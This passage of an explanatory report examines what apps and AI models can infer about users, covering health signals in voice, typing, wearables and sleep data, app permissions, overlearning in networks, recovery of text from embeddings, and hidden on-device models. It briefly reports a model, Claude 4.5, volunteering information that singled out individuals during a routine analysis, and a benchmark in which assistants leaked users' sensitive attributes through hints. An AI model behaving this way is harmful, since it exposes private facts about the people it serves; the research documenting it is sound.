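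- Plant identifiers and foraging apps receive outdoor scenes, often from gardens or regular walks.
- Camera translators receive signs and menus, which are among the best clues to a street.
- Calorie counters receive kitchen tables and restaurant interiors.
- Room-design apps receive the kind of interior photo that Raven matches to listings.
- Photo editors receive almost anything, including holiday pictures.

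The studies described here did not use pictures sent to single-purpose apps, and the risk must vary greatly from app to app. A tight crop of a wild orchid suggests a region at most, and a crop of a supermarket houseplant suggests even less, but a translation app may receive a photo of a sign that identifies the street.

An app may also not need to guess a user's location from a photo. Seek's rounded coordinates, accurate to about a kilometre, are more accurate than the best model's guesses for most of the photos in these tests. Inferring location from the picture matters mainly when the user has refused to share a location, or when the photo shows somewhere other than where the user is now. Some products offer this inference as a feature. KQED described Google's "location estimation", which guessed where users had taken their photos by comparing them with about a million landmarks. Users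 could turn it off.

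## What voices, faces, typing and movement reveal about health

Illness can change how a person speaks, types, moves and sleeps, so a recording of these activities may contain signs of disease that the person never mentioned. The strongest evidence comes from wrist-worn devices, and companies already sell some of these inferences to the wearers. Speech can reveal illness too, but models trained on one group of speakers have sometimes done much worse on another. There is less evidence about typing, ordinary photos and meal diaries.

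### Depression in speech

People with depression often speak slowly, pause a lot and vary their pitch and loudness less than usual, which makes their speech sound flat. Researchers link this to the general slowing of movement and thought in many depressive episodes. Some signs also appear in a transcript, because depressed people tend to use more words about sadness and more absolute words, such as "always" and "never".

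A study at the university hospital in Aachen, Germany, compared 44 patients with major depression and 52 healthy people. A model using ten features of their speech separated the groups with an AUC of 0.93, about as well as a standard questionnaire. Menne, Dörr and colleagues then trained models on the Aachen recordings and tested them at another German clinic, in Oldenburg (*Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, 2026). Although participants at both clinics told one positive and one negative story, the AUC in Oldenburg was only 0.63.

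Differences in recording conditions seem to explain part of the drop. When telling the negative story, depressed patients had more shimmer and jitter (tiny irregularities in the loudness and pitch of a voice) than healthy people in Aachen, but less in Oldenburg. Menne and colleagues concluded that these features reflected the recording conditions more than the illness. The lengths of pauses and utterances were more reliable signs, associated with depression at both clinics. The Oldenburg group had only about 40 people, so the 0.63 is uncertain.

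Real phone calls gave better results. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) used 2,007 recorded calls between members of an American health insurer and its case managers. In each call, the case manager had gone through a standard depression questionnaire, scored here from 0 to 24. Annotators masked that part of the recording, and a model predicted the score from the member's voice and words in the rest of the call. On 671 calls whose scores the developers had not seen, the AUC was between 0.79 and 0.83, depending on the severity of depression the model had to detect. The predicted score was off by about 4 points on average, and each grade of severity covers about 5 points.

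These calls are the closest evidence for what a transcription company could infer, but they were an easier case. Many of the case managers were mental health specialists, so members had a reason to talk about how they felt. The average score in the test was 10.9, which counts as moderate depression. Someone dictating a shopping list or discussing a budget gives a model less evidence of their mood. The test calls also came from the same insurer as the calls used to tune the model, so the study does not show how well the model would work elsewhere.

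The insurer had recorded the calls for quality control and training, and Ellipsis Health, which developed the model, analyzed them afterwards. The study therefore shows that a company can look for depression in calls it has already stored, but not that the insurer does so routinely.

A Brazilian study, *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages*, used voice messages, which are closer to everyday recordings. But the speakers performed set tasks, such as describing their week or counting from 1 to 10, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample lacked diversity.

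### Parkinson's disease in speech

Parkinson's disease impairs control of muscles, including those used for speaking, so a patient's voice may become quiet, monotonous or unclear. In many studies, people hold a single vowel, which makes an unsteady voice easier to measure. The review *Development of Neurodegenerative Disease Diagnosis and Monitoring from Traditional to Digital Biomarkers* cites one such study that reached an AUC of 0.96 with vowels recorded on smartphones.

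Such figures are weak evidence of how well a model would perform on new speakers. Another review, *Voice-Based Detection of Parkinson’s Disease Using Machine and Deep Learning Approaches*, covers 69 studies and finds that fewer than 15 percent tested their models on outside data. In the others, a model could have scored well by recognizing the recording equipment, the language or the kind of people in each group.

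*A Machine Learning Approach to Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* used recordings of 121 patients and 82 healthy people, made in a hospital room with a tablet about 30 cm from the mouth. Men made up 56 percent of the patients but only 39 percent of the healthy group, so a model that detected only the speaker's sex would separate the two groups with an AUC of about 0.59. The patients were also three years older on average, and voices change with age. Researchers can correct for such differences, but a high score alone doesn't show that the correction worked.

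These are all research results. There seems to be no documented case of a transcription company inferring Parkinson's disease from its customers' voices, and such a company's recordings would seldom include someone holding a steady vowel close to a microphone.

### Typing rhythm

Parkinson's disease also makes finger movements slower and less regular. Software can detect this from how long a person holds down each key, without knowing which words they typed. In *Computer keyboard interaction as an indicator of early Parkinson's disease* (2016), Giancardo and colleagues compared 42 people with early Parkinson's and 43 without it, and reported an AUC of 0.81. A later study by the same group found that the method worked less well when people typed at home (AUC 0.76) than in the clinic (0.83).

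Both studies were small and used physical keyboards. On a phone, predictive text and swiping would remove or alter some of the keystroke timing. A grammar checker that replaces the phone's keyboard can record every tap, but one that receives a pasted letter gets no timing data, so it couldn't make the inference.

Other traces of phone use may be related to health. Stanford HAI's *What Your Phone Knows Could Help Scientists Understand Your Health* (2026) describes a research platform that can record taps, swipes, location and steps. Earlier work by the same team linked patterns of phone use to weekly changes in mental health. The article gives no accuracy figures, and the volunteers had agreed to far more monitoring than a single app could normally do.

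### Faces, eyes and X-rays

Parkinson's disease can reduce facial expression, a symptom called hypomimia. For *Unmasking Parkinson's Disease with Smiles* (2023), 1,059 people recorded themselves on webcams while imitating a smile, disgust and surprise. A program tracked points on their faces, and a model was used to detect reduced movement. For the smile videos, the model's AUC was 0.89 on held-out participants from the main collection, 0.82 on people from a separate US clinic and 0.81 on people from Bangladesh.

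That is a much smaller drop than in the depression study, and the use of webcams makes the result more relevant to everyday video. The model measured movement, which a single photo in an editing app doesn't record. A video call does, but the participants in these tests smiled on request rather than spontaneously.

*Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (Poplin et al., 2018) describes a model trained on photos of the back of the eye from about 284,000 patients. The model predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 and smoking status with an AUC of 0.71. The result for sex surprised specialists because eye doctors had not known how to tell a man's retina from a woman's.

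Gichoya and colleagues reported something similar in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022). Their models predicted patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists can't do. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, including on data from other hospitals. The researchers tested obvious explanations, such as differences in body weight or disease, but none came close to accounting for the result. The models still worked on heavily filtered copies of the images, and nobody could say exactly what the models had detected.

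These results show that a person cannot tell that an image is harmless just by looking at it. However, in the megastudy of face photos described earlier, the models did no better than chance on most attributes. Retinal photos also require special equipment, and an ordinary selfie does not show the retina. The results are therefore most relevant to companies that receive medical images, but they are also a reason not to assume that a cropped photo is safe because it looks empty.

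### Movement and heart rate

A wrist sensor can detect a tremor within seconds, an uneven walk within minutes, and restless nights or long periods of inactivity over days. Until recently, most health studies reduced these recordings to a few totals, such as steps or hours of sleep.

In *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement*, Wang, McGagh and colleagues (2026) used the full recording instead. Their model, Sensori, is a foundation model, meaning it learned general patterns from a large amount of unlabelled data and can be adapted to many tasks. It learned by reconstructing hidden stretches of a day and by identifying which days belonged to the same person. It turns each day into an embedding of 768 numbers, which a simple statistical model can use to predict a trait or a disease. The data came from 122,640 people in Britain, China and the United States.

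A model could tell men from women almost perfectly from these numbers, with an AUC between 0.97 and 1.00 in four groups, two of which were not used in training. One day of movement was nearly as informative as a week. The average and variability of movement gave an AUC of at most 0.64, so the information about sex is in the fine pattern of movement rather than in how active someone is. The embedding, combined with age, sex and body mass index, also predicted smoking status, with an AUC between 0.83 and 0.91 in three of the groups.

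The results for disease come only from UK Biobank, a large British health study, though the test participants lived in different regions from those used for training. Wang and colleagues started with a model that used each person's age, sex, body mass index, ethnicity, smoking and drinking. Adding wrist-movement data clearly improved the detection of 52 of 102 existing conditions. The AUC rose by 0.24 for multiple sclerosis, 0.22 for Parkinson's disease and 0.20 for bipolar disorder, but the median gain among the 52 was only 0.06. Detection of the other 50 conditions did not clearly improve, and for three of them it got worse. UK Biobank volunteers tend to be healthier than the general population, so the study may include few people with severe illness.

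The patterns Sensori finds are stable enough that they might also allow a company to link two unnamed recordings of the same person. On a scale where 1 means identical, two days from the same person had a typical similarity of 0.94, and days from different people 0.61. The researchers didn't try to re-identify anyone. They have published the model, so a company that holds raw wrist recordings would not have to train its own.

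Many fitness apps receive only hourly or daily summaries. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) trained a model on such summaries of 27 measures, including steps, heart rate and walking speed, from about 162,000 volunteers with Apple devices. iPhone apps can read these types of data if the user gives permission. The table shows the AUC for four conditions that the researchers tried to detect week by week. The simple method used the average and variability of each measure, plus the person's age, sex and body mass index. The last column adds a second model, which analyzes the watch's optical pulse signal.

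| Condition | Simple method | Model of the 27 measures | With the pulse signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Diabetes | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Respiratory infection | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Injury | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Much of the ability to detect pregnancy and diabetes therefore did not depend on a foundation model. The figures may not apply to other people, because the participants were all US residents who owned an iPhone and an Apple Watch and had volunteered for a health study. Erturk and colleagues tested the model on people it had not been trained on, but not on an outside dataset. Some of the health information was self-reported.

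Google has trained a model called SensorFM on data from even more people, five million wearers of Fitbit and Pixel watches (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*). The researchers tested it on 35 tasks with 13,985 other people. It did better than demographic details alone on 24 of the 30 tasks where they compared the two. For some conditions, including insulin resistance and heart disease, demographic details were already strong predictors, and only the largest version of the model may have improved on them. Many of the labels came from questionnaires or people's own reports of a diagnosis.

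### Health inferences already on sale

Companies already sell watches that infer health conditions. In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared an Apple Watch feature that warns wearers of possible high blood pressure. The watch shines light into the skin to detect how the blood vessels respond to each heartbeat. An algorithm looks for signs of high blood pressure in this data over 30 days, without measuring blood pressure itself.

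Apple (2025) tested the feature on 1,863 people with no previous diagnosis, comparing its alerts with a month of home readings from a blood pressure cuff. It alerted 241 of the 585 people with high blood pressure (41.2 percent sensitivity) and wrongly alerted 99 of the other 1,278 (92.3 percent specificity). Apple had chosen a threshold that would limit false alarms, and as a result the feature missed more than half of those affected.

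An alert is more likely to be correct for an older wearer, because high blood pressure is more common in older people. *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026) summarizes an analysis that applied Apple's results to a representative sample of Americans. For people under 30, an alert raises the probability of high blood pressure from 14 to 47 percent, so just over half of the alerts in that group would be wrong. For people aged 60 or over, an alert raises the probability from 45 to 81 percent. If someone in this older group gets no alert, the probability is still 34 percent.

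Google announced a comparable blood pressure feature in August 2026, along with one for insulin resistance, which can lead to diabetes. Both were due in September. According to *Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features* (Thng, 2026), the insulin feature uses a foundation model trained on data from five million users. Engadget's *Google's newest Pixel Watch feature can monitor your blood pressure* describes the study behind the insulin feature, in which Google compared data such as resting heart rate, steps and sleep with participants' blood tests. Google states in the fine print that the features are for general wellness and not meant to screen for diabetes or high blood pressure. That limits how wearers should use the results, but Google still has an estimate of something they may not know.

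These products report to the wearer, who has chosen to use them. They show that companies can make such inferences from ordinary use on a large scale, but they are not evidence that Apple or Google passes the results to insurers or advertisers.

### A night in a sleep clinic

Sleep recordings combine signals from several parts of the body, and sleep often changes before doctors diagnose a brain or heart disease. Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, trained a model, SleepFM, on more than 585,000 hours of recordings from about 65,000 people. They tested whether it could predict from one night's recording which of 1,041 conditions would later appear in a patient's medical record. It did well on 130 of them, scoring at least 0.75 on both AUC and a similar measure that accounts for how soon people fall ill. The AUC was 0.93 for Parkinson's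 disease and 0.87 for dementia.

Age and sex account for part of this. SleepFM used both, and its AUC for prostate cancer was 0.90. In a group with equal numbers of men and women, sex alone would give an AUC of 0.75, because women don't get prostate cancer. Thapa and colleagues therefore compared SleepFM with a model that used age, sex, body mass index and ethnicity. SleepFM raised the average AUC from 0.62 to 0.72 for neurological conditions and from 0.74 to 0.79 for circulatory ones, but only from 0.73 to 0.76 for tumors.

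Most of the patients had gone to a clinic because a doctor suspected a sleep disorder or another illness. The researchers counted a condition as a future one if it first appeared in the medical record more than seven days after the sleep recording, so some patients may already have had symptoms. SleepFM also predicted stroke, heart failure and death from heart disease well in 2,000 people from another study, but only after the researchers had adapted it using data from 3,291 other people in that study. They could compare only six heart and circulatory conditions there.

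SleepFM used recordings of brain waves, heart signals, muscle activity and breathing, most of which require electrodes on the body, so its results don't show what a bedside phone could infer. Simpler sensors can still detect some conditions. According to the review *Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease*, a wrist device worn at home for two weeks could detect a disorder in which people act out their dreams. This disorder often appears years before a diagnosis of Parkinson's.

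The same review describes a system that detected Parkinson's disease by using radio waves to measure breathing during sleep. In a test on 99 people, it had a sensitivity of 86 percent and a specificity of 83 percent. But only about 1 percent of people over 60 have the disease, according to *On the Suitability of Data Augmentation Techniques to Improve Parkinson’s Disease Detection* (Ríos-Urrego, Ruiz-Romero and colleagues, 2026). If a company used the system on everyone in that age group, about 19 in 20 of the people it flagged would not have Parkinson's.

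### Meals and purchases

People change what they eat and buy when they become pregnant or ill, sometimes before they know why. The best-known commercial use of these changes is by the American retailer Target. Charles Duhigg's *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (New York Times Magazine, 2012) reported that Target's statisticians had found about 25 products, including unscented lotion and certain supplements, that together indicated whether a customer was pregnant. Target used the resulting score to time its coupons but did not publish the score's accuracy.

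Medical researchers have since looked for early signs of cancer in shopping records. Brewer and colleagues (2023) compared the loyalty-card records of 153 British women with ovarian cancer and 120 without it. The women with cancer had bought more painkillers and indigestion remedies, and the difference was visible about eight months before diagnosis. This is a difference between groups, and most people who buy indigestion tablets do not have cancer. The women had agreed to share their records, and patients who agree may differ from those who don't.

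There seems to be no comparable test of how accurately meal diaries reveal a user's health. Entries in a calorie counter could reasonably suggest pregnancy if a user gave up wine, coffee and soft cheese in the same week, or diabetes if someone recorded the carbohydrates in every snack. But people also change their diets for fashion, religion or a partner's allergy, so these guesses could be wrong.

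### Clinical tests and ordinary use

A transcription company's recordings differ from those in most speech studies because several people may talk at once, and software may compress the sound or remove background noise. This processing could distort small signs such as jitter, but it would affect pauses and word choice less. Customers don't normally supply a diagnosis with their recordings, so the company would also need a model trained on people whose health was known. It could buy one, as the insurer's work with Ellipsis Health suggests, but the Oldenburg result gives reason to expect it to do worse on new speakers.

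A fitness company is in a much better position because it often has months of data from the same type of device. In the Sensori study, predictions of most traits improved as the researchers added days of data, and the second day usually brought the largest gain. The company can also ask a small group of users to take blood tests or answer health questions, then apply what it learns to everyone else, as Google did for insulin resistance.

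A fitness or calorie app may also have collected the best predictors when the user signed up. Age, sex and weight were among the strongest predictors of several conditions in the wearable studies, and calorie counters routinely ask for all three. A user who fills in the profile but refuses to connect a watch withholds more unusual data, but for some common diseases that data would add little.

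## Does a narrow function limit what a tool can infer?

Even a calorie counter can estimate its users' risk of some diseases, but many people would still expect it to infer less about them than a general chatbot does. That expectation assumes that a narrow tool receives less information about its users and computes less from it. Each assumption is true of only some tools.

### The argument for narrow tools

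The premise about input is that a narrow tool receives less information about its users. People send a plant identifier pictures of plants, but they may tell a chatbot about a rash, a tax bill and a quarrel with a sister in the same week. Longer records do support more inferences, as the tests on Reddit histories showed.

The computation premise is that a narrow tool computes only what its task requires. A model that can output only plant names will never output the word "epilepsy", even if a photo shows epilepsy medicine beside the plant.

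Either premise would be enough to protect the user. Even a very capable model can infer almost nothing about the user from a photo that shows only a leaf, and a medicine box in the picture does no harm if the software computes only the species. The argument therefore fails only for tools that receive revealing inputs and can also infer more than their function requires.

### What an app can infer from a phone

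The assumption that a single-purpose tool receives only the data it needs is easiest to doubt on a phone, where an app's permissions can cover far more than its task requires. Radway and colleagues tested what an app could infer from a set of common permissions. In the United States, 465 people installed an app called Priva-See on their own phones and gave it access to their photos, contacts, calendar and current location. On iPhones it also read their reminders. The app uploaded up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, and ten photos.

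When selecting photos, it prioritized screenshots, favorites, pictures with coordinates, and folders with words such as "private" or "secret" in their names. Two of Meta's openly available Llama models then drew conclusions about health, politics, relationships and similar matters. A further step selected the five conclusions about each person that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right. The process took less than three minutes on average.

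Participants rated 48.8 percent of these conclusions accurate, 16.7 percent somewhat accurate and 17.8 percent extremely inaccurate. The rest fell between those last two ratings. About one conclusion in twelve concerned a medical condition. The model inferred that one participant had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and named the drug, from a calendar entry celebrating two months on it. It also gave another participant's car insurance policy number, which it had read from a photo of the insurance card. The accuracy figure therefore mixes real inferences with facts stated outright in the data.

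Some of the conclusions were also so vague that they could hardly be wrong. Nearly a quarter were about the user "or someone close to" the user. One was that the user or someone close to them was applying for Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people. Most adults know somebody who fits that description. Others combined several common traits, such as owning a home in a suburb and having a fairly high income.

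The participants knew the truth about themselves, so their ratings are better evidence than the researchers' guesses used to label the Reddit comments. But people tend to accept general statements as accurate descriptions of themselves. The researchers could have measured this effect by also showing participants some conclusions about other people. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many of the "accurate" ratings reflect information from the phone.

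For context, Radway and colleagues cite an earlier finding that major data brokers were right only 24.4 percent of the time about people's age bracket and gender. The comparison is loose because the brokers had to answer a fixed question about each person, whereas Priva-See could choose the five statements it was most likely to get right. Its score resembles precision, and the study did not measure recall.

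A third of the errors that the researchers classified were about money, for example when the model inferred that someone in a rich neighborhood must be rich. The participants were poorer than the average American, which may have made this mistake more common. Another 12 percent were inferences that were true of somebody else. In one case the model inferred that a user had a personal connection to a horse, but the person in the photo was the user's daughter.

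The study tested all the permissions together, so it can't show what one of them would reveal alone. Only 15 percent of the models' explanations referred to photos, and 36 percent referred to location. Radway and colleagues regard the models' accuracy as a lower bound, since a large company would have better models and far more computing power. That is plausible for a company with the same access, but one that received only a picture of a leaf would have much less to work with, even with more computing power.

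For narrow tools, the study mainly shows that an app's function does not determine what data it can access. A photo editor with access to the whole album could search it for screenshots and insurance cards, even if the user only opens holiday pictures. After seeing the results, participants were less comfortable granting each of the four kinds of access, and the change was largest for photos. Many had probably not realized how much the photo permission covered.

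### What a network learns besides its task

If a tool does receive a revealing picture, its user has to rely on the computation premise, that the tool infers only what its task requires. But even a model with a single task may pick up more than that.

A neural network that classifies pictures first turns each picture into a set of numbers, called features, that describe patterns in it. A final stage turns the features into a label. In symbols,

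z = E(x) and y = C(z)

Here x is the picture, E is the part of the network that extracts the features z, and C is the part that turns them into the label y. The user sees only y. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) tested for what they called overlearning, where z also reveals things that the network was never trained to predict.

The experiment had three steps.

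1. Train a network on a simple task, such as telling men's faces from women's.
2. Take other examples for which a sensitive attribute is known, such as race, and use the network to compute the features of each.
3. Train a second network to predict the attribute from the features alone, and test it on new examples.

| What the network learned to predict | What its features revealed | Accuracy by guessing | Accuracy from features |
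|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, from a face | Race | 43% | 62% |
| Sex, from a face | Which of 500 people it was | 1% | 34% |
| Indoors or outdoors, from a photo | Exact type of scene | 1% | 31% |
| Writer's age, from a tweet | Which of 151 people wrote it | 7% | 38% |
| Star rating, from a review | Which of 137 people wrote it | 16% | 33% |
| Risk of death, from medical records | Patient's age group | 16% | 33% |

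Learning these attributes would have done little to improve the networks' performance on their tasks. In the photos used for the race test, sex and race were almost unrelated, so information about race would hardly have helped a network predict sex. Even when Song and Shmatikov trained networks on faces of a single race, the features revealed the race of people in new photos with 61 to 62 percent accuracy, about as well as when the training photos included all the races.

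The researchers conjecture that this happens because networks learn general features useful for many tasks. The early layers of a network trained to recognize sex closely resembled those of one trained to recognize race, and the resemblance appeared very early in training. Training on more varied faces also changed the features more.

They also tried to train the networks to hide the sensitive attribute, and concluded that this either failed or ruined the network for its original task. Their results are more mixed. One method cut accuracy at recognizing scene types from 31 to 2 percent, close to guessing, and lowered the indoor-outdoor classifier's own accuracy by less than 2 points. But it ruined a different network, whose accuracy at recognizing people fell from 77 to 30 percent. Such methods also require the developer to list in advance every attribute to hide, and to have training examples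 of each.

Overlearning is a smaller threat to users than the name suggests. The features a network computes from a picture contain nothing about a person that isn't already in the picture, so a company that has the picture gains nothing by studying the features. They matter when the picture stays on the phone and the features leave it. Some systems do this to protect privacy, running the first layers of a network on the phone and the rest on a server. If the whole network runs on the phone and the app discards the features, no one can draw these inferences from them.

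Overlearning can also make it easier for a company to adapt a classifier built for one purpose to another, though the company still needs labelled examples. Song and Shmatikov retrained their networks to predict the sensitive attribute directly, using 2 to 10 percent as much data as the original training. On six of the seven tasks, the retrained network always did better than one trained from scratch on the same small set. The gain reached 15 points for identifying people from faces. On the medical records, it was close to zero or slightly negative.

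These were small networks by today's standards, and none identified plants or counted calories. Many current tools start from a large model trained on varied data. If the researchers' reasoning is right, that should make overlearning more likely.

### Recovering text from embeddings

Products that store embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts or pictures, have the same problem. A transcription tool might keep an embedding of each passage so that users can search old meetings by topic. If the vendor deleted the transcripts but kept the embeddings, it could still hold private information without realizing it.

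*Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020) applied Song and Shmatikov's approach to text and found that embeddings could reveal sensitive attributes unrelated to their purpose. Protective training reduced the success of such inferences by 80 percent, but the recovery of the original words by only 30 percent.

Later work has focused on recovering the words. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) describes a program that guesses the text behind a stored embedding, then repeatedly computes the guess's embedding, compares it with the stored one and corrects the guess. The program recovered full names from the embeddings of clinical notes. The paper concludes that companies should protect embeddings as carefully as the original text.

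Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, report that the 2023 method, at its best, recovered 92 percent of short texts exactly. They tried a version of it on newer commercial embeddings, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4 percent of health-related prompts word for word, ignoring capitals and stray spaces, compared with 24.5 percent of general prompts and 14.4 percent of Wikipedia sentences. With Mistral's embeddings, it recovered 31.6 percent of health prompts.

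The high figure for health prompts may partly reflect their wording. The researchers selected the prompts by keyword from a public collection, and many probably began with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". A program that has learned such phrases can guess much of the text. Elaasar and Lopes did not test how well the program would do without the embedding, and they warn against applying the result to medical records.

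They also did not measure how often the program recovered a sensitive detail, such as the name of the illness. The exact-match rate could be misleading in either direction. A reconstruction with one small word wrong would count as a failure but still reveal the illness. One that replaced "gout" with "asthma" would be nearly identical to the original text but name the wrong illness. Even so, a vendor that keeps only embeddings can't assume it has deleted its users' words.

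An attacker needs the stored embeddings, access to the model that produced them, and a program trained for that model. Elaasar and Lopes took about 62 hours on five graphics processors to train such a program for the OpenAI model. That takes real effort, but a small company or a well-equipped thief could do it.

### Models that users do not know about

An app can also run models with no obvious connection to the function on the screen. West, Thiemt and colleagues (2024), in *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels*, found such models in Instagram and TikTok. Neither is a narrow tool, but they provide the best-documented case of what an app computes without disclosing it to the user.

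The researchers recorded the apps' internal activity on Android phones and searched the records for signs of machine learning, such as lists of probabilities. They then fed the apps tens of thousands of images to see what the models produced. For TikTok, they showed faces on a screen in front of the phone's camera for two weeks.

When a user selected a photo for an Instagram Reel (a short video), a model on the phone scored it for 512 concepts, including "child", "beard", "jewelry", "wine" and "nudity". The app computed the scores before the user posted anything and kept the ten highest for further processing. Whenever TikTok's camera was open, a model counted the faces in view and estimated each person's age and sex, even if the user had not chosen a filter or started recording. The app saved the results in an encrypted file on the phone.

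The estimates were often wrong. TikTok's median age estimate for children under three was 13 years. Instagram's model gave higher scores for "great_wall_of_china" to pictures of Asian women than to those of any other group, even though the researchers had replaced every background with plain grey. A company that relied on these scores could hold false information about its users as well as private information.

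West and colleagues could not determine what the apps used the results for. Face filters have to find a face, and age estimates might help detect children. The study does not show that either company sent the results to its servers or used them for advertising. It covered versions of the apps from before March 2024, and later versions may behave differently.

In an article from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Jack West explains that modern phones are fast enough to run such models on their own, which saves companies money and lets them use more data. Processing pictures on the phone limits who receives them, but it can also make it practical to analyze every camera frame, since sending them all to a server would be expensive.

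Users had little idea that this was happening. In the follow-up study *Impressively Scary*, West, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025) showed the two models to 21 people, who watched the results change in front of the camera. Ten had assumed that the apps analyzed pictures at every stage, from opening a photo to posting it. Of the other 11, only one expected any analysis when a user opened a photo. One participant, who had sometimes used the phone in the shower, was dismayed to learn that TikTok's model ran whenever the camera was open.

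The researchers asked 11 participants whether it would help if the data never left the phone. Six said it would not change their view, mostly because they didn't trust the companies. The researchers also read both apps' privacy policies and could not confidently match either model to anything in them.

There is no comparable study of plant identifiers or calorie counters, and a small vendor has less reason than a social network to estimate its users' ages. But here too, an app's function shows only what it tells the user, and finding out what else it computes requires a technical examination.

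### Why a wrapper can answer other questions

A wrapper such as Plant ID, which relies on Gemini, has a narrow function but uses a general-purpose model. With a different prompt, Gemini could use the same photo to read the label on a medicine box or suggest where a church tower stands. A vendor that keeps the prompt on its server could change it without updating the app, and users would see no difference. If the vendor had stored their old pictures, it could run new prompts on those too.

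A general-purpose model differs from a specialized one mainly in how little work it takes to infer something extra. Song and Shmatikov needed thousands of labelled faces and a second network to recover race from their network's features, and they would have had to repeat that work for another attribute. A vendor using a general-purpose model only has to add a sentence to the prompt. Priva-See is the closest evidence that this is enough. Its Llama models had no special training in profiling people, but they produced conclusions about health, religion and politics when the researchers asked for them. Nobody seems to have tested this on a wrapper that people actually use.

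A plant-identifying wrapper ordinarily gets back only the name of a plant, so the model produces no statement about the user's health even if it could infer one. This protects users, but only as long as the vendor chooses to keep it that way. The protection is also imperfect because general-purpose models sometimes volunteer information, as Claude 4.5 did when it singled out individuals during a routine data analysis. A wrapper that stores the model's full replies could therefore collect private facts that nobody requested.

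Model providers could bar vendors from asking such questions. Google's rules for its AI models prohibit handling personal data without legally required consent, but an app like Priva-See has the user's consent to read the raw data. Radway and colleagues know of no Google policy that specifically bans using Gemini to infer private facts from that data, and they recommend that providers adopt such a ban.

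### A broad assistant for comparison

The case for narrow tools also depends on how much a general assistant would expose. A general assistant may remember what its user has said and write to other people on the user's behalf. Even if its messages never mention the user's illness, they may contain enough hints for a recipient to infer it.

In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how often an assistant's reply lets the recipient infer something sensitive about the user. They invented ten users and gave the assistant a memory of 27 ordinary facts about each one's work, hobbies and daily life. They also added three records to each memory that indicated one sensitive attribute, such as type 1 diabetes, pregnancy, Judaism or financial distress. The assistant then used the memory to answer a routine message about a hotel, a flight or a company dinner. Another model, playing the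 recipient, read the reply and offered up to three guesses about the user's private attributes.

The researchers left out the few cases in which the task required the assistant to take the sensitive records into account. To correct for lucky guesses, they repeated the test without those records and subtracted how often the recipient still named the attribute. They also ran every test with and without an instruction to include only the personal details the recipient needed.

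| Assistant's model | Attribute named, with privacy instruction | Attribute inferred, with privacy instruction | Attribute inferred, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% | 40.8% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% | 26.1% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% | 55.7% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% | 61.3% |

With the instruction, three of the models named the attribute in fewer than 1 percent of cases, yet the recipient could still infer it in 16 to 25 percent. Most of the hints came from the assistants' attempts to be helpful. An assistant booking a hotel for someone with diabetes might ask for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. Asking only whether the room had a refrigerator would have met the need without revealing the reason. The instruction hardly affected how well the assistants did their tasks,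 so at least some of the exposure was unnecessary.

The gap between naming and inferring depends partly on how the researchers defined naming. They counted an attribute as named only if the reply contained a word from a short list. The list for Judaism contained "Jewish", "Judaism" and "Jew", so a request for a kosher meal counted as a hint. A statement that the traveler would be carrying insulin also counted as a hint, in this case of diabetes. Many people would call these direct disclosures.

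The rates also overstate the risk from a single message, because the researchers generated five replies in each case and counted a leak if any of them gave the attribute away. The memories were artificial, and 24 of the 30 sensitive records named the attribute. Naming it seems to have mattered little, since GPT-6.1-Sol's replies were about as revealing when the researchers removed the attribute names and left the other details.

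Huang and colleagues did not test any narrow tools, but some such tools could not leak information in this way. A plant identifier that returns a species name and keeps no memory has no record of its user's pregnancy and no way to send one to a caterer. This is the clearest advantage of a narrow function, but it limits only what other people learn from the tool's output, not what the vendor could infer from the input. A calorie counter would lose some of this advantage if it stored its users' habits and sent meal requests to restaurants.

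A broad assistant can also become narrower. Huang and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, filtering the assistant's memory before each task so that the model drafting the reply sees only what the task requires. An assistant built this way might have less information for a given request than a carelessly designed single-purpose app.

### When each premise holds

The premise that a single-purpose tool receives little information holds when the tool gets only the item its user selected, the item contains little besides what the task needs, and the vendor can't link it to other records about the same person. A tightly cropped photo of a leaf, sent to an app that requires no account, comes close to meeting these conditions. The premise is false for an app that can read the user's whole photo album, whatever the app's function. It is also false for many tools that work as advertised. A transcriber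 needs the entire conversation and a sleep tracker needs data from the entire night, so their narrow function does little to limit what they receive.

The premise that the computation is narrow holds when a specialized model outputs only its label, the app discards both the picture and the features, and no other model examines the input. A small species model on a phone can meet these conditions. Users would have to trust the vendor that it does, though, since West and colleagues needed specially prepared phones to find out what two of the world's most popular apps were doing. In a wrapper, the computation is narrow only while the vendor keeps its prompt narrow and the model answers only the question.

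When an input lacks the information needed for a sensitive inference, this protects the user more than the tool's narrow function does, because the protection doesn't depend on what anyone does later. A vendor can rewrite a prompt, add a model in the next update or re-examine stored pictures, but it can't find a medicine box in a photo that never showed one. In a single request, someone who sends a general chatbot a photo cropped to a leaf may therefore reveal less than someone who lets a plant identifier read every photo on their phone.

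## Does a narrow product limit where the data goes?

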